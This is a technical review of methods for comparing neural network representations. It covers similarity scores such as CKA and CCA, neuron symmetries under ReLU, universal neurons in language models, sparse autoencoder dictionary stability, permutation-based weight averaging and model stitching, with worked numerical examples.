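On the four inputs, b₁ is 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and b₂ is 0, −1.41, 1.41 and 0. Each of B's neurons has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each of A's. A third network, C, is the same as A except that its second neuron's values are three times as large. In this table, a perfect match is 0 for the two distances and 1 for the other scores.

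| Score | A and B (rotated) | A and C (one neuron tripled) |
|---|---|---|
| Average CCA correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0.46 |
| One-to-one matching distance | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Average correlation of matched neurons | 0.71 | 1 |

Two layers can therefore have a CKA of 1 without any matching neurons. In larger layers, the correlations between individual neurons can be much weaker. If 512 neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a rotation can mix all of them equally into every new neuron. No new neuron then correlates above about 0.04 with any original neuron, but CKA is still 1.

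The table also shows that CKA does not follow the symmetries of a ReLU network. It falls when a neuron's activation is tripled, which is a symmetry of the network, but stays at 1 under a rotation, which generally is not. Of the scores in the table, only the correlation of matched neurons is unchanged by the tripling and falls under the rotation.

### Which differences should count?

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score should disregard rotations but not every invertible map. One reason is that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the activation vectors are linearly independent, some invertible map can turn its activations into those of any other such layer. A score that disregards invertible maps therefore gives all these layers the same result, whatever they compute.

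Their other reason is that training doesn't affect all directions equally. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. CCA gives the same score whether two networks agree only in these high-variance directions or only in low-variance ones.

Khosla and Williams object to the common argument that rotations can be disregarded because the next weight matrix can undo them. They argue that the activation function can give the layer a privileged basis, and illustrate this with the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an image classifier. Many of these filters detect edges at particular angles. After a random rotation the edge detectors largely disappear, but CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance treat the original and rotated filters as equivalent.

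### Deriving the allowed transformations from the activation function

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, looked for every invertible matrix A that has a partner B such that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. Applying A before the activation function then has the same effect as applying B after it, and the next layer can undo B. For ReLU, three kinds of test vector are enough to find the answer:

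1. Let z be 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. ReLU doesn't change z, so column i of B must equal ReLU applied to column i of A.
2. Let z be −1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Now ReLU(z) is zero, so ReLU(Az) must be zero as well. Column i of A therefore has no negative entries, and B equals A.
3. Let z be 1 in position i and −1 in position j. The condition becomes ReLU(column i − column j) = column i. Wherever column i is positive, column j must be zero.

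Each row of A therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, which is positive. Since A is invertible, it can only reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors. GeLU, the smooth variant of ReLU used in GPT-2, allows only reordering. Squaring allows any non-zero scaling, so tripling a neuron's value before the activation function multiplies its output by nine.

Godfrey and colleagues used this result to build a version of Procrustes distance for ReLU layers. It scales each neuron's activations to length 1 and then finds the best one-to-one pairing. They converted the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, and compared 32 pairs of small image classifiers that differed only in random seed.

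| Layer | Reordering and scaling | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Under the score's formula, 0.62 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.71 between paired neurons, and 0.44 to about 0.38, so the networks are not reordered and rescaled copies of one another. Rotations give higher scores, as Godfrey and colleagues expected, because they include every reordering and many other transformations. The table has no score for unrelated networks, so it can't show how much of the similarity is due to chance.

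Another of their experiments supports the idea that ReLU makes single neurons special. They counted how many units in a layer of an image classifier responded to a recognisable concept, then rotated the layer and counted again. The number fell in a standard network but not in a version without the layer's final ReLU.

### Neurons that recur in image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks similar to AlexNet from different random starts. The networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. Li and colleagues correlated every channel of one network with every channel in the same layer of another, across a large set of validation images. Many channels had no partner with a correlation above 0.5:

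| Convolutional layer | Channels without a partner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Most first-layer neurons therefore have a counterpart by this standard, but few fourth-layer neurons do. The result didn't depend much on using correlation. When Li and colleagues used mutual information instead, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

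A neuron without a partner may still share a small subspace with neurons in the other network. For example, one network might use six filters to represent faces where the other uses five, leaving one unmatched in a one-to-one pairing. To test for shared subspaces, Li and colleagues predicted each channel of one network from a weighted sum of the other's channels, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 of the 96 channels gave a good prediction. In the second, an average of 2.5 of the 256 channels predicted almost as well as all of them. Small groups of neurons therefore match in these layers even where single neurons don't. In the later layers, the predictions were poor with or without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations differed or the fitting had failed.

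Scoring neurons by their best partners can mislead because wide layers offer more chances of a good match. Khosla and Williams give the example of two uncorrelated sets of three neurons and a third layer that contains all six. Each small set matches the large layer perfectly, which could suggest that the small sets also match each other. Khosla and Williams's soft matching score is only 0.5 between each small set and the large layer, because half of the large layer's neurons have no good partner in the small set.

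They also tested whether the neurons' own axes match better than arbitrary ones. They compared image classifiers by soft matching while gradually rotating one network's activations away from its neurons' axes. Similarity fell steadily with rotation in both early and late layers, whereas rotation would have made no difference if only the spaces matched. This happened for networks that differed in random seed, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training data. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) also report consistent axes between individual brains, and between brains and networks.

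These experiments show that neurons match better than chance, but they do not show that every neuron has a counterpart. They are therefore compatible with *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), which found, according to Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, that networks do not converge to a unique basis.

### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied feedforward neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens of text. To account for chance matches, they repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, which approximates a rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is its best correlation with a real neuron minus its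 best correlation with a mixed one, averaged over the four other models.

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The threshold is a convention, so this isn't an exact count of the neurons that recur. A neuron with a close counterpart in one other model usually had one in all four of the others.

Gurnee and colleagues called these neurons universal. Most had a clear interpretation. Some responded to words that start with a particular letter, some to the token after a comma, and others to medical text. Universal neurons usually had large weights and were active on few tokens.

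The share of universal neurons was 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. These two models have the same number of feedforward neurons, so size alone can't explain the difference. GPT-2 small also had more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, about 1,530 against 1,253. Dravid and colleagues, who used a different criterion, had found more matches in larger models.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that few neurons recurred across them. These universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Disabling them significantly raised the loss, and disabling those in the first layer affected predictions most.

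### When matching spaces force matching neurons

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that a match between spaces sometimes forces a match between neurons. Their theorems concern a neuron's value before the activation function. Suppose one affine map turns network A's values in one layer into network B's, and another does the same in the next layer. If ReLU is between the layers, each of A's first-layer neurons creates a kink in the next layer's values where its own value crosses zero. An affine map that preserves all the information can't remove this kink, so B must have a neuron whose value crosses zero on the same inputs. The two neurons' values are then multiples of each other, and a negative multiple also counts as a match.

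The 45-degree rotation is an example of what this rules out. After ReLU, A's outputs bend where a₁ = 0 or a₂ = 0, and B's bend where a₁ = −a₂ or a₁ = a₂. If the next layers use these neurons and the data cross the bends, no affine map can relate those layers, even though CKA is 1 before the ReLU.

The guarantee covers only neurons that the network uses, meaning that their values cross zero on the data and their outgoing weights are not all zero. If a network of this design needs at least m used neurons to solve the task, then at least m neurons in A's layer must have counterparts. For example, if the task requires 100 used neurons and the layer has 400, the theorem guarantees matches for only a quarter of the layer. Harder tasks raise m and so guarantee more matches. The bound for approximate agreement weakens as the errors grow, by an amount that depends on the set of networks considered.

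A second theorem states that if two networks' final layers are linearly related and every earlier layer is minimal, the neurons in those earlier layers match, except for a negligible set of weight settings. Equal outputs can establish the linear relation between the final layers, so the theorem would let us infer neuron matches from behaviour without recording activations. But we can't tell from behaviour whether a network is minimal, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks are.

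In the earlier network ReLU(ReLU(x + a) − 1 − a), the first crease can move without changing the output, although neither neuron can be removed. The second theorem can therefore hold only if its layer-by-layer definition of "minimal" excludes such networks.

For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi prove similar results about feedforward neurons, and about attention heads up to their internal symmetries. The results don't extend to single coordinates of the residual stream, because no activation function acts on those coordinates separately. The results also don't guarantee a high CKA score, because one network may contain more copies of a neuron than the other.

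### A weak preference in the residual stream

The residual stream's own coordinates are nevertheless slightly privileged in trained models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models from six families, including Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They recorded each model's activations on 627 sentences. They used some of the sentences to match each coordinate in one model to the most correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on the rest.

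Across the comparisons with a Pythia model, the correlation averaged 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. This difference was small but appeared in all 12 comparisons. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed and data order scored higher, at 0.30, but lost about as much under rotation. The best rotation that de Varda and colleagues found scored far higher than the original coordinates in every case.

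Random axes therefore account for most of the 0.27, so the residual streams match mainly in the spaces they span, not in their individual coordinates. This fits McCann's finding that the best rotation between two training runs was far from a reordering of the coordinates. Averaging over many coordinates and models can detect a weak preference for particular axes that McCann's measure would have missed.

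The preference comes mostly from training. In pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, the original coordinates had an advantage of 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues, like earlier researchers, suspect the Adam optimizer. They suggest that if a coordinate gets most of its input from a few feedforward neurons, it may respond to the same things as those neurons. Neurons that recur across models could then produce coordinates that recur too.

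### Features depend on the dictionary

Researchers can compare the features that sparse autoencoders find instead of comparing coordinates. But this adds another source of disagreement, because the autoencoders start from random weights. Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap between dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the same feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. Only the dictionaries' random seeds differed, so differences between networks can't explain why the other 70% of features didn't match.

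Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in several layers of three language models. It was worse in TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, than in ReLU autoencoders that penalise total feature strength. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

Others regard the instability as a fault of the method. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that careful choices of architecture and training can make dictionaries highly consistent. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, which can be rescaled against each other and can learn separate directions. Its modified training made dictionaries from different seeds more similar, including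 65,000-feature dictionaries for a layer of Gemma 2 2B.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) attributes inconsistent features to the encoder, which has to estimate all the feature strengths in a single pass. Its method instead searches for the best strengths for each activation vector before updating the dictionary. The method recovered known features in artificial data almost perfectly, and it was more consistent than existing methods on vision and language models.

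*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the strengths assigned to directions are often unstable even when the directions themselves are fairly stable. Two dictionaries could then contain the same feature but assign it to different inputs.

Agreement between dictionaries can also be an artefact of how they were initialised. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines a type of autoencoder that had seemed especially stable. The runs in the original comparison had started with identical decoder weights, so their agreement didn't show that training had brought them together. The paper recommends measuring the distance between dictionaries throughout training, to see whether they converge from different starting points. McCann's dictionaries may have the same problem.

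Some features that don't recur across training runs still belong to subspaces that do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a dictionary trained from another seed. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But they were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear, which suggests that the dictionaries often covered the same subspace but divided it into different features.

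Testing a feature's stability this way takes a lot of compute because it requires training several dictionaries. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that six statistics that take little compute, all from a single training run, could predict which features of a TopK dictionary would recur.

Comparing two networks' features fairly requires a baseline from within each network. If two dictionaries for the same network share only 30% of their features, a 25% overlap between different networks is nearly as high as one could expect, so it gives little evidence about whether the networks differ.

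## Can neurons be matched by reordering one network's weights?

Similarity scores compare how neurons respond to recorded inputs. A different test uses the weights by reordering the neurons of one network, averaging its weights with those of the other, and checking whether the averaged network still works. In many cases it does, but this is weaker evidence about individual neurons than it first appears.

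### The loss barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two trained networks, and let L be the loss, which measures error on the task. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the weights (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B trace a straight line from the first network to the second. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along this line, compared with a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

B = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)].

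If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. Some researchers measure the barrier only at the midpoint, where it can be negative because the averaged network sometimes does better than both originals.

Averaging the earlier network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with its swapped copy gave a network that outputs 0 everywhere. If the loss is the squared difference from the originals' shared output of 1 at x = 4, the barrier between them is 1, and undoing the swap removes it.

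In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that neuron order is also the main cause of the barrier between real networks. They proposed that if two networks are wide enough and are trained on the same task with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then with high probability some reordering brings the barrier close to zero. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Entezari and colleagues found barriers of nearly zero between very wide fully connected networks that classified handwritten digits, but that the barriers rose sharply in networks with more than a few layers.

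### Matching as an assignment problem

The neurons in a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons can be ordered in about 10³⁴⁹⁸ ways, which is too many to test. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proposed three methods for finding a good order.

Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and scores every possible pair of neurons in a layer. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Suppose the scores are correlations, and each layer has three neurons:

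| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Taking the highest score first would pair A1 with B1, then A3 with B3, and leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.8. The best pairing is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.3, even though A1's closest partner is B1. Finding the best pairing is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves quickly without trying every pairing. Ainsworth and colleagues score each pair by the dot product of the two neurons' activations, so the pairing with the highest total also has the smallest total squared difference between paired neurons' activations. They found that correlations worked equally well.

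Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together, or equivalently gives them the largest dot product. Write each neuron of f as its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, which gives (1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, −1). Suppose another training run produces (0.9, −1.1, −1) and (1.1, 0.1, 0.9). The dot products are:

| | Second run, neuron 1 | Second run, neuron 2 |
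|---|---|---|
| f, neuron 1 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| f, neuron 2 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Keeping the order gives a total of 0, and swapping gives 5, so weight matching swaps the neurons.

With two or more hidden layers, the scores in one layer depend on the orders chosen for the neighbouring layers. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination of orders is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can always do it quickly. Their method visits the layers in random order, solves each layer's assignment problem while holding the other layers fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. The method takes seconds to a few minutes, but it can stop at a combination that isn't the best.

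The third method trains the neuron order to lower the loss at the midpoint, using a straight-through estimator. It gave the lowest barriers in the experiments by a fairly small margin, but took far more computation.

All three methods only reorder neurons, so they can't correct differences in scale. If one network contains ReLU(x) and the other contains the equivalent 0.5 ReLU(2x), averaging the weights of this correctly matched pair gives 0.75 ReLU(1.5x), which equals 1.125 ReLU(x).

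Recovering a known shuffle is much easier than matching separately trained networks. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, note that most existing methods can undo a shuffle applied to a copy of a network. They also studied networks that each store a three-dimensional scene in their weights. When these networks were trained independently, the table of scores was noisy and ambiguous, and a wrong pairing in one layer could lead weight matching to wrong pairings in the next. Their method works from input to output and settles on definite pairs gradually, which reduced the barriers.

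### Wider networks have lower barriers

Ainsworth and colleagues reached a barrier of zero for digit classifiers with all three methods. They also reached zero between two wide ResNets (a common type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder set of photographs, reordering removed 67% of the barrier.

Lim and colleagues later measured midpoint barriers with and without Git Re-Basin:

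| Network | Original order | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.188 | −0.006 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 |
| ResNet eight times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 |

Reordering removed about 38% of the barrier for the ordinary ResNet and 81% for the wide one. The failure in narrow networks could mean that the search missed a good order or that none exists. Ainsworth and colleagues note that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, because nobody can check all the orders. They suggest that linear maps relate the activations of separately trained networks, and that in infinitely wide networks some of these maps are reorderings. If so, two narrow networks could have matching activation spaces without having neurons that match one to one.

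Ainsworth and colleagues could not remove the barrier early in training, but it gradually became removable as training went on. Frederik Benzing and colleagues found that a neuron order chosen at the end of training can also connect the two networks at their random starting weights. This suggests that the starting weights already influence which neurons will pair up.

### Averaging weakens the activations

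Jordan and colleagues found that reordering often fails in deep networks because averaging the weights reduces the variance of the neurons' values. If two matched neurons in the first hidden layer have values X₁ and X₂ before the activation function, the averaged neuron computes (X₁ + X₂)/2. When X₁ and X₂ have the same variance and a correlation of r, the variance of the averaged neuron is (1 + r)/2 times the original. Matched neurons typically had a correlation of only about 0.4, so averaging removes about 30% of the variance.

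The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the loss of variance tends to build up across layers. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, only about 3% would remain after ten layers. In averaged image classifiers, Jordan and colleagues found that variance fell more than tenfold by the final layers. In a 35-layer network, the last activations were nearly the same for every input, so the network could hardly tell images apart.

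Their repair, called REPAIR, rescales and shifts each neuron of the averaged network until its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two originals. The accuracy of the averaged networks rose sharply:

| Averaged network | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50 with double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

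The original ResNet18 networks had an accuracy of 95.5%, so almost no barrier remained. On ImageNet, the repaired ResNet50 was still about 20 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and the double-width version was about 13 points less accurate.

The same effect explains an apparent contradiction between earlier results. Singh and Jaggi had found a barrier of 16 percentage points between standard ResNets, even with a more flexible matching method, while Ainsworth and colleagues had found none after replacing the usual normalisation, BatchNorm, with LayerNorm. BatchNorm applies fixed constants after training, so the loss of variance accumulates from layer to layer, whereas LayerNorm recalculates the scale for every input and can restore some of the lost variance. When Jordan and colleagues averaged wide ResNets without repair, accuracy was 90.3% with LayerNorm and 32.3% with BatchNorm.

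Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that these results support only a modified form of the conjecture, because a repaired network no longer lies on the straight line between the two original networks.

### Averaging transformers

Reordering neurons is often not enough to connect two transformers by a straight line of low loss, because transformers have other symmetries that change the weights but not the function. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, search for one rotation of the whole residual stream, an order for the neurons in each feedforward layer, and a matching of the attention heads. They compare heads by their query-key and value-output products, which don't depend on the coordinates inside a head. They can then train this alignment to lower the loss along the line.

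Theus and colleagues report the first linear paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between vision transformers. They also find that "soft" matches, in which one neuron can correspond to a mixture of several, sometimes work better than one-to-one pairs. A soft match generally changes the network's function slightly, so it is not an exact symmetry.

Tran and colleagues first match the heads and then align the coordinates inside each matched pair. In their main test, they took a six-layer transformer, gave its first attention layer new random weights, and retrained only that layer. They did this several times and averaged pairs of the resulting networks. Matching only the order of the heads left between 41% and 96% of the original barrier, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Also aligning the coordinates inside the heads left about 7% to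 12%, so most of the barrier that remained after matching the heads came from the free choice of coordinates inside them.

That test is easier than matching independent networks because all the other layers are identical. When Tran and colleagues retrained every attention and feedforward layer, they found linear connectivity only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or on three large text datasets, even after trying many head orders and random seeds.

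This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 result of Theus and colleagues, but Tran and colleagues describe aligning heads and feedforward neurons without rotating the residual stream, and they don't train the alignment on the task. Either difference could explain why they didn't find a path. They also say their failures don't prove that no path exists, because nobody has a complete list of a deep transformer's symmetries or a way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

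### What a low barrier proves

A reordering can make averaging work, and so give a low barrier, even when the two networks behave differently. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, so that one network trained mostly on the first fifty classes and the other mostly on the last fifty. The networks had different strengths, but after weight matching, an average of the two had a lower loss on the full test set than either network.

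Equal behaviour doesn't guarantee a low barrier either. The reflected network 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x) computes the same function as f, but its incoming weights are −1 where those of f are 1. The incoming weights average to zero however we order the neurons, so the midpoint network outputs 0.5 for every input. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed another case in which no reordering gives linear connectivity. They conclude that connectivity depends on which solutions SGD tends to find, and that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it.

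The order that works need not be unique either. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, compared weight matching with the straight-through estimator on the same pairs of networks. They measured how much each method reduced the distance between the two sets of weights, as well as the barrier that remained at the midpoint:

| Network | Distance reduction, weight matching | Barrier | Distance reduction, straight-through | Barrier |
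|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.035 | none | 0.060 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.167 | none | 0.119 |
| Fully connected, clothing images | 17.9% | −0.183 | 2.9% | −0.342 |
| Fully connected, digits | 20.3% | −0.033 | 8.9% | −0.037 |

The distances differ, so the two methods must have chosen different orders, yet both orders gave low barriers. If a single correct pairing exists, at least one of these orders must pair some neurons wrongly. There are so many possible orders that a method that searches directly for a low loss can find one with a low barrier without pairing similar neurons.

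Even in the table's best case, weight matching left about 80% of the distance between the two networks, so it doesn't succeed by making them nearly identical. Ito and colleagues explain its success through singular vectors. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which reads its input along one direction, multiplies the result by a strength (the singular value) and writes it along another direction (the two directions are the singular vectors). The strengths were almost the same in separately trained networks, but the directions differed. Weight matching mainly aligned the directions of the strongest parts. Hidden activations lie mostly along these directions, so aligning them preserves much of what a layer does even if the weaker parts don't match.

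The alignment was still limited. On a scale where 1 means that all the directions coincide, VGG11 and ResNet20 reached at most about 0.2, even when Ito and colleagues counted only the strong directions. With the straight-through estimator, these networks scored below 0.04. This explanation requires a few important directions to agree, but each direction usually involves many neurons, so no neuron needs an exact counterpart.

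The correlation of 0.4 between matched neurons leads to the same conclusion. At that correlation, a linear fit from one neuron explains only 16% of its partner's variance. The matching algorithm must give every neuron a partner, even when no good match exists. The averaged network can still perform well after repair despite poor matches.

Comparing three networks is a stricter test, because if neurons have true counterparts, matching networks B and C to network A should also match B to C. Ito and colleagues found a smaller barrier between B and C with weight matching than with the straight-through estimator, as one would expect if weight matching finds directions that all three networks share. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering, from a strong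 form, in which one reordering of a network connects it to all the others. It argues that earlier evidence supports only the weak form, but its own experiments with three networks give some support to the strong form, because the barriers fell as the networks became wider.

The same paper found that a single reordering can align two networks at every step of their training, and another can align them at every step of pruning, the gradual removal of weights. A match between two networks can therefore be stable even if it is not unique.

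### Giving neurons fixed identities

Researchers can try to make each neuron take the same role in every run, instead of matching neurons after training. Lim and colleagues did this with what they call W-asymmetric networks, in which some of each neuron's incoming weights are fixed at random values that training can't change. Every neuron has a different pattern of fixed weights, and all runs share the same patterns and values. Swapping two neurons would require swapping their fixed weights too, which the architecture doesn't allow.

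The second design replaces the activation function with one that mixes neurons through a fixed random matrix. This also removes the reordering symmetry, but worked less well than the first design.

Two W-asymmetric ResNets had a midpoint barrier of 0.934 without matching, compared with 2.041 for ordinary ResNets after Git Re-Basin. At eight times the width, the barriers were 0.031 and 0.509. Yet the weights of two trained W-asymmetric networks were often about as far apart as those of two ordinary networks, further evidence that distance alone doesn't determine the barrier.

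The fixed weights had to be large. Lim and colleagues typically drew them with a standard deviation of about 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights. Smaller fixed weights also remove the exact symmetry, so removing it can't be the whole explanation.

### Symmetries that survive on the data

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why the size of the fixed weights matters. Two neurons with different wiring can still be interchangeable on the inputs a network actually receives, because real data usually lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. For example, if a neuron gets no input from one pixel of an image, neighbouring pixels can often supply the missing value. A change that breaks the symmetry in weight space may therefore make little difference on the data.

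Their theory measures how large two neurons' weights would need to be for the neurons to swap roles. A function's realization cost for a neuron is the smallest length of the neuron's trainable weight vector that lets it compute that function on the data. Weight decay and gradient descent tend to favour small weights, so training is more likely to give a role to a neuron that can perform it with small weights.

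Suppose every input has the form (s, εs, t, εt), where s and t vary and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The inputs have four coordinates but only two dimensions. Neuron 1 can read the first and fourth coordinates, and neuron 2 the second and third. Neuron 1 can read s directly with a weight of 1, but it sees t only as εt and needs a weight of 1/ε to recover it. For neuron 2 it is the other way round. If one neuron must compute ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(t), the sum of their squared weights is:

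| ε | Neuron 1 reads s, neuron 2 reads t | Neuron 1 reads t, neuron 2 reads s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 20,000 |

At ε = 1 the neurons are connected differently but can swap roles without penalty, so the symmetry still holds on the data. At ε = 0.01 they can still swap, but the penalty is so large that training should almost always produce the first arrangement. At ε = 0 they cannot swap.

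Bürgin and colleagues prove that randomly blocking some connections usually has little effect when the data's variation is spread evenly over many coordinates, as they expect in real data. Blocking connections can assign roles only when a few coordinates carry most of the variation, as in the example with small ε.

When the fixed weights are large, a neuron can take over another's role only if its trainable weights cancel the difference between their fixed weights. The difficulty grows with the square of this difference, counting only the directions in which the data vary. If the data have few dimensions, many neurons will have nearly the same fixed weights in those directions and can trade places easily. For m neurons and k-dimensional data, the theory's lower bound on the smallest difference scales as √k · m^(−2/k). With 64 neurons, the factor m^(−2/k) is about 0.02 for two dimensions and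 0.77 for 32.

### Testing the theory

In experiments with digits and CIFAR-10, networks whose only fixed weights were blocked connections had high barriers without matching. Activation matching reduced these barriers about as well as it did for ordinary networks, so the neurons were still ordered differently in different runs. With large fixed weights, the fully connected networks were linearly connected without matching, and the ResNets were partly so. Their original neuron order was nearly as good as the best order activation matching could find.

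Bürgin and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions in artificial data. They trained networks with 64 neurons per layer and large fixed weights, then averaged pairs of them without matching:

| Dimensions of the data | Drop in training accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|
| 2 | 46.4 percentage points |
| 8 | 15.7 percentage points |
| 32 | 6.1 percentage points |

The same kind of intervention was much less effective when the data had few dimensions, as the theory predicts. Each figure is an average over only two pairs of networks.

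Another experiment fixed no weights except those of blocked connections. Each input had 20 coordinates and contained two random numbers, each copied into one to ten of those coordinates. Networks could be averaged without matching their neurons when there were few copies, but the barrier was high when there were many, because neurons with different connections could still receive the same two numbers.

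Large fixed weights also make averaging easier, largely regardless of what the networks learn. If the trainable part of each neuron is small compared with its fixed part, the neuron switches on and off at nearly the same inputs in both runs. Averaging the weights then nearly averages the activations, and Bürgin and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error. Neurons in the two runs resemble each other partly because neither run moved them far from the random weights they share.

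Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can't approximate certain functions well if its trainable weights stay small compared with its fixed ones. Making neurons easier to identify across runs in this way can therefore leave a network less able to learn the features that a task needs.

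## What does it show when parts of two networks can be joined?

Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable layer. Unlike averaging, it leaves both networks' weights unchanged. If the stitched network performs well, the late layers can use what the early layers produce. Experiments since 2022 give strong reasons to doubt the further conclusion many researchers drew, that the two networks represent their inputs in the same way.

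### How stitching works

Split each network into an early and a late part, so that the front network computes F₂(F₁(x)) and the end network computes G₂(G₁(x)). The joined network is

G₂(T(F₁(x))),

where T is the stitching layer. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Train both networks, then freeze their weights.
2. Choose where to cut each network. Most experiments cut two networks of the same architecture at the same layer.
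3. Insert T. It is usually an affine map, T(a) = Ma + c, where M is a matrix and c is a list of constants. In a convolutional network, the same M mixes the channels at every position in the image. In a transformer, the same M acts on every token's vector.
4. Adjust M and c, and nothing else.
5. Test the joined network on new data and compare its accuracy with that of the end network alone. The loss in accuracy is called the stitching penalty.

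There are two main ways to fit T. Task loss matching minimises the average of

L(G₂(T(F₁(x))), y),

where y is the correct answer for x and L is the loss on the task. Some researchers use the end network's own output in place of y. Direct matching instead minimises the average of

‖T(F₁(x)) − G₁(x)‖,

the distance between the mapped activations and those that G₂ normally receives. It uses no labels and takes no account of what G₂ does. For an affine T, least squares gives a solution without any gradient descent.

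The two methods can disagree even when the networks compute exactly the same function. Let the end network be the earlier ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and let the front network be its mirrored version, 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x). The late part of the end network subtracts its second hidden activation from its first. If T adds 1 to the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, this happens:

| x | Front network's activations | After T | End network's normal activations | Joined output |
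|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (2, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| −1 | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 3) | 1 |

The joined network gives the correct output for every x, so task loss matching succeeds perfectly. But T often produces activations that never occur in the end network. In that network, a second activation of 3 always comes with a first activation of 4, never 3. No affine T can make direct matching succeed, because both front neurons output zero for every x above 1 while the end network's activations keep growing.

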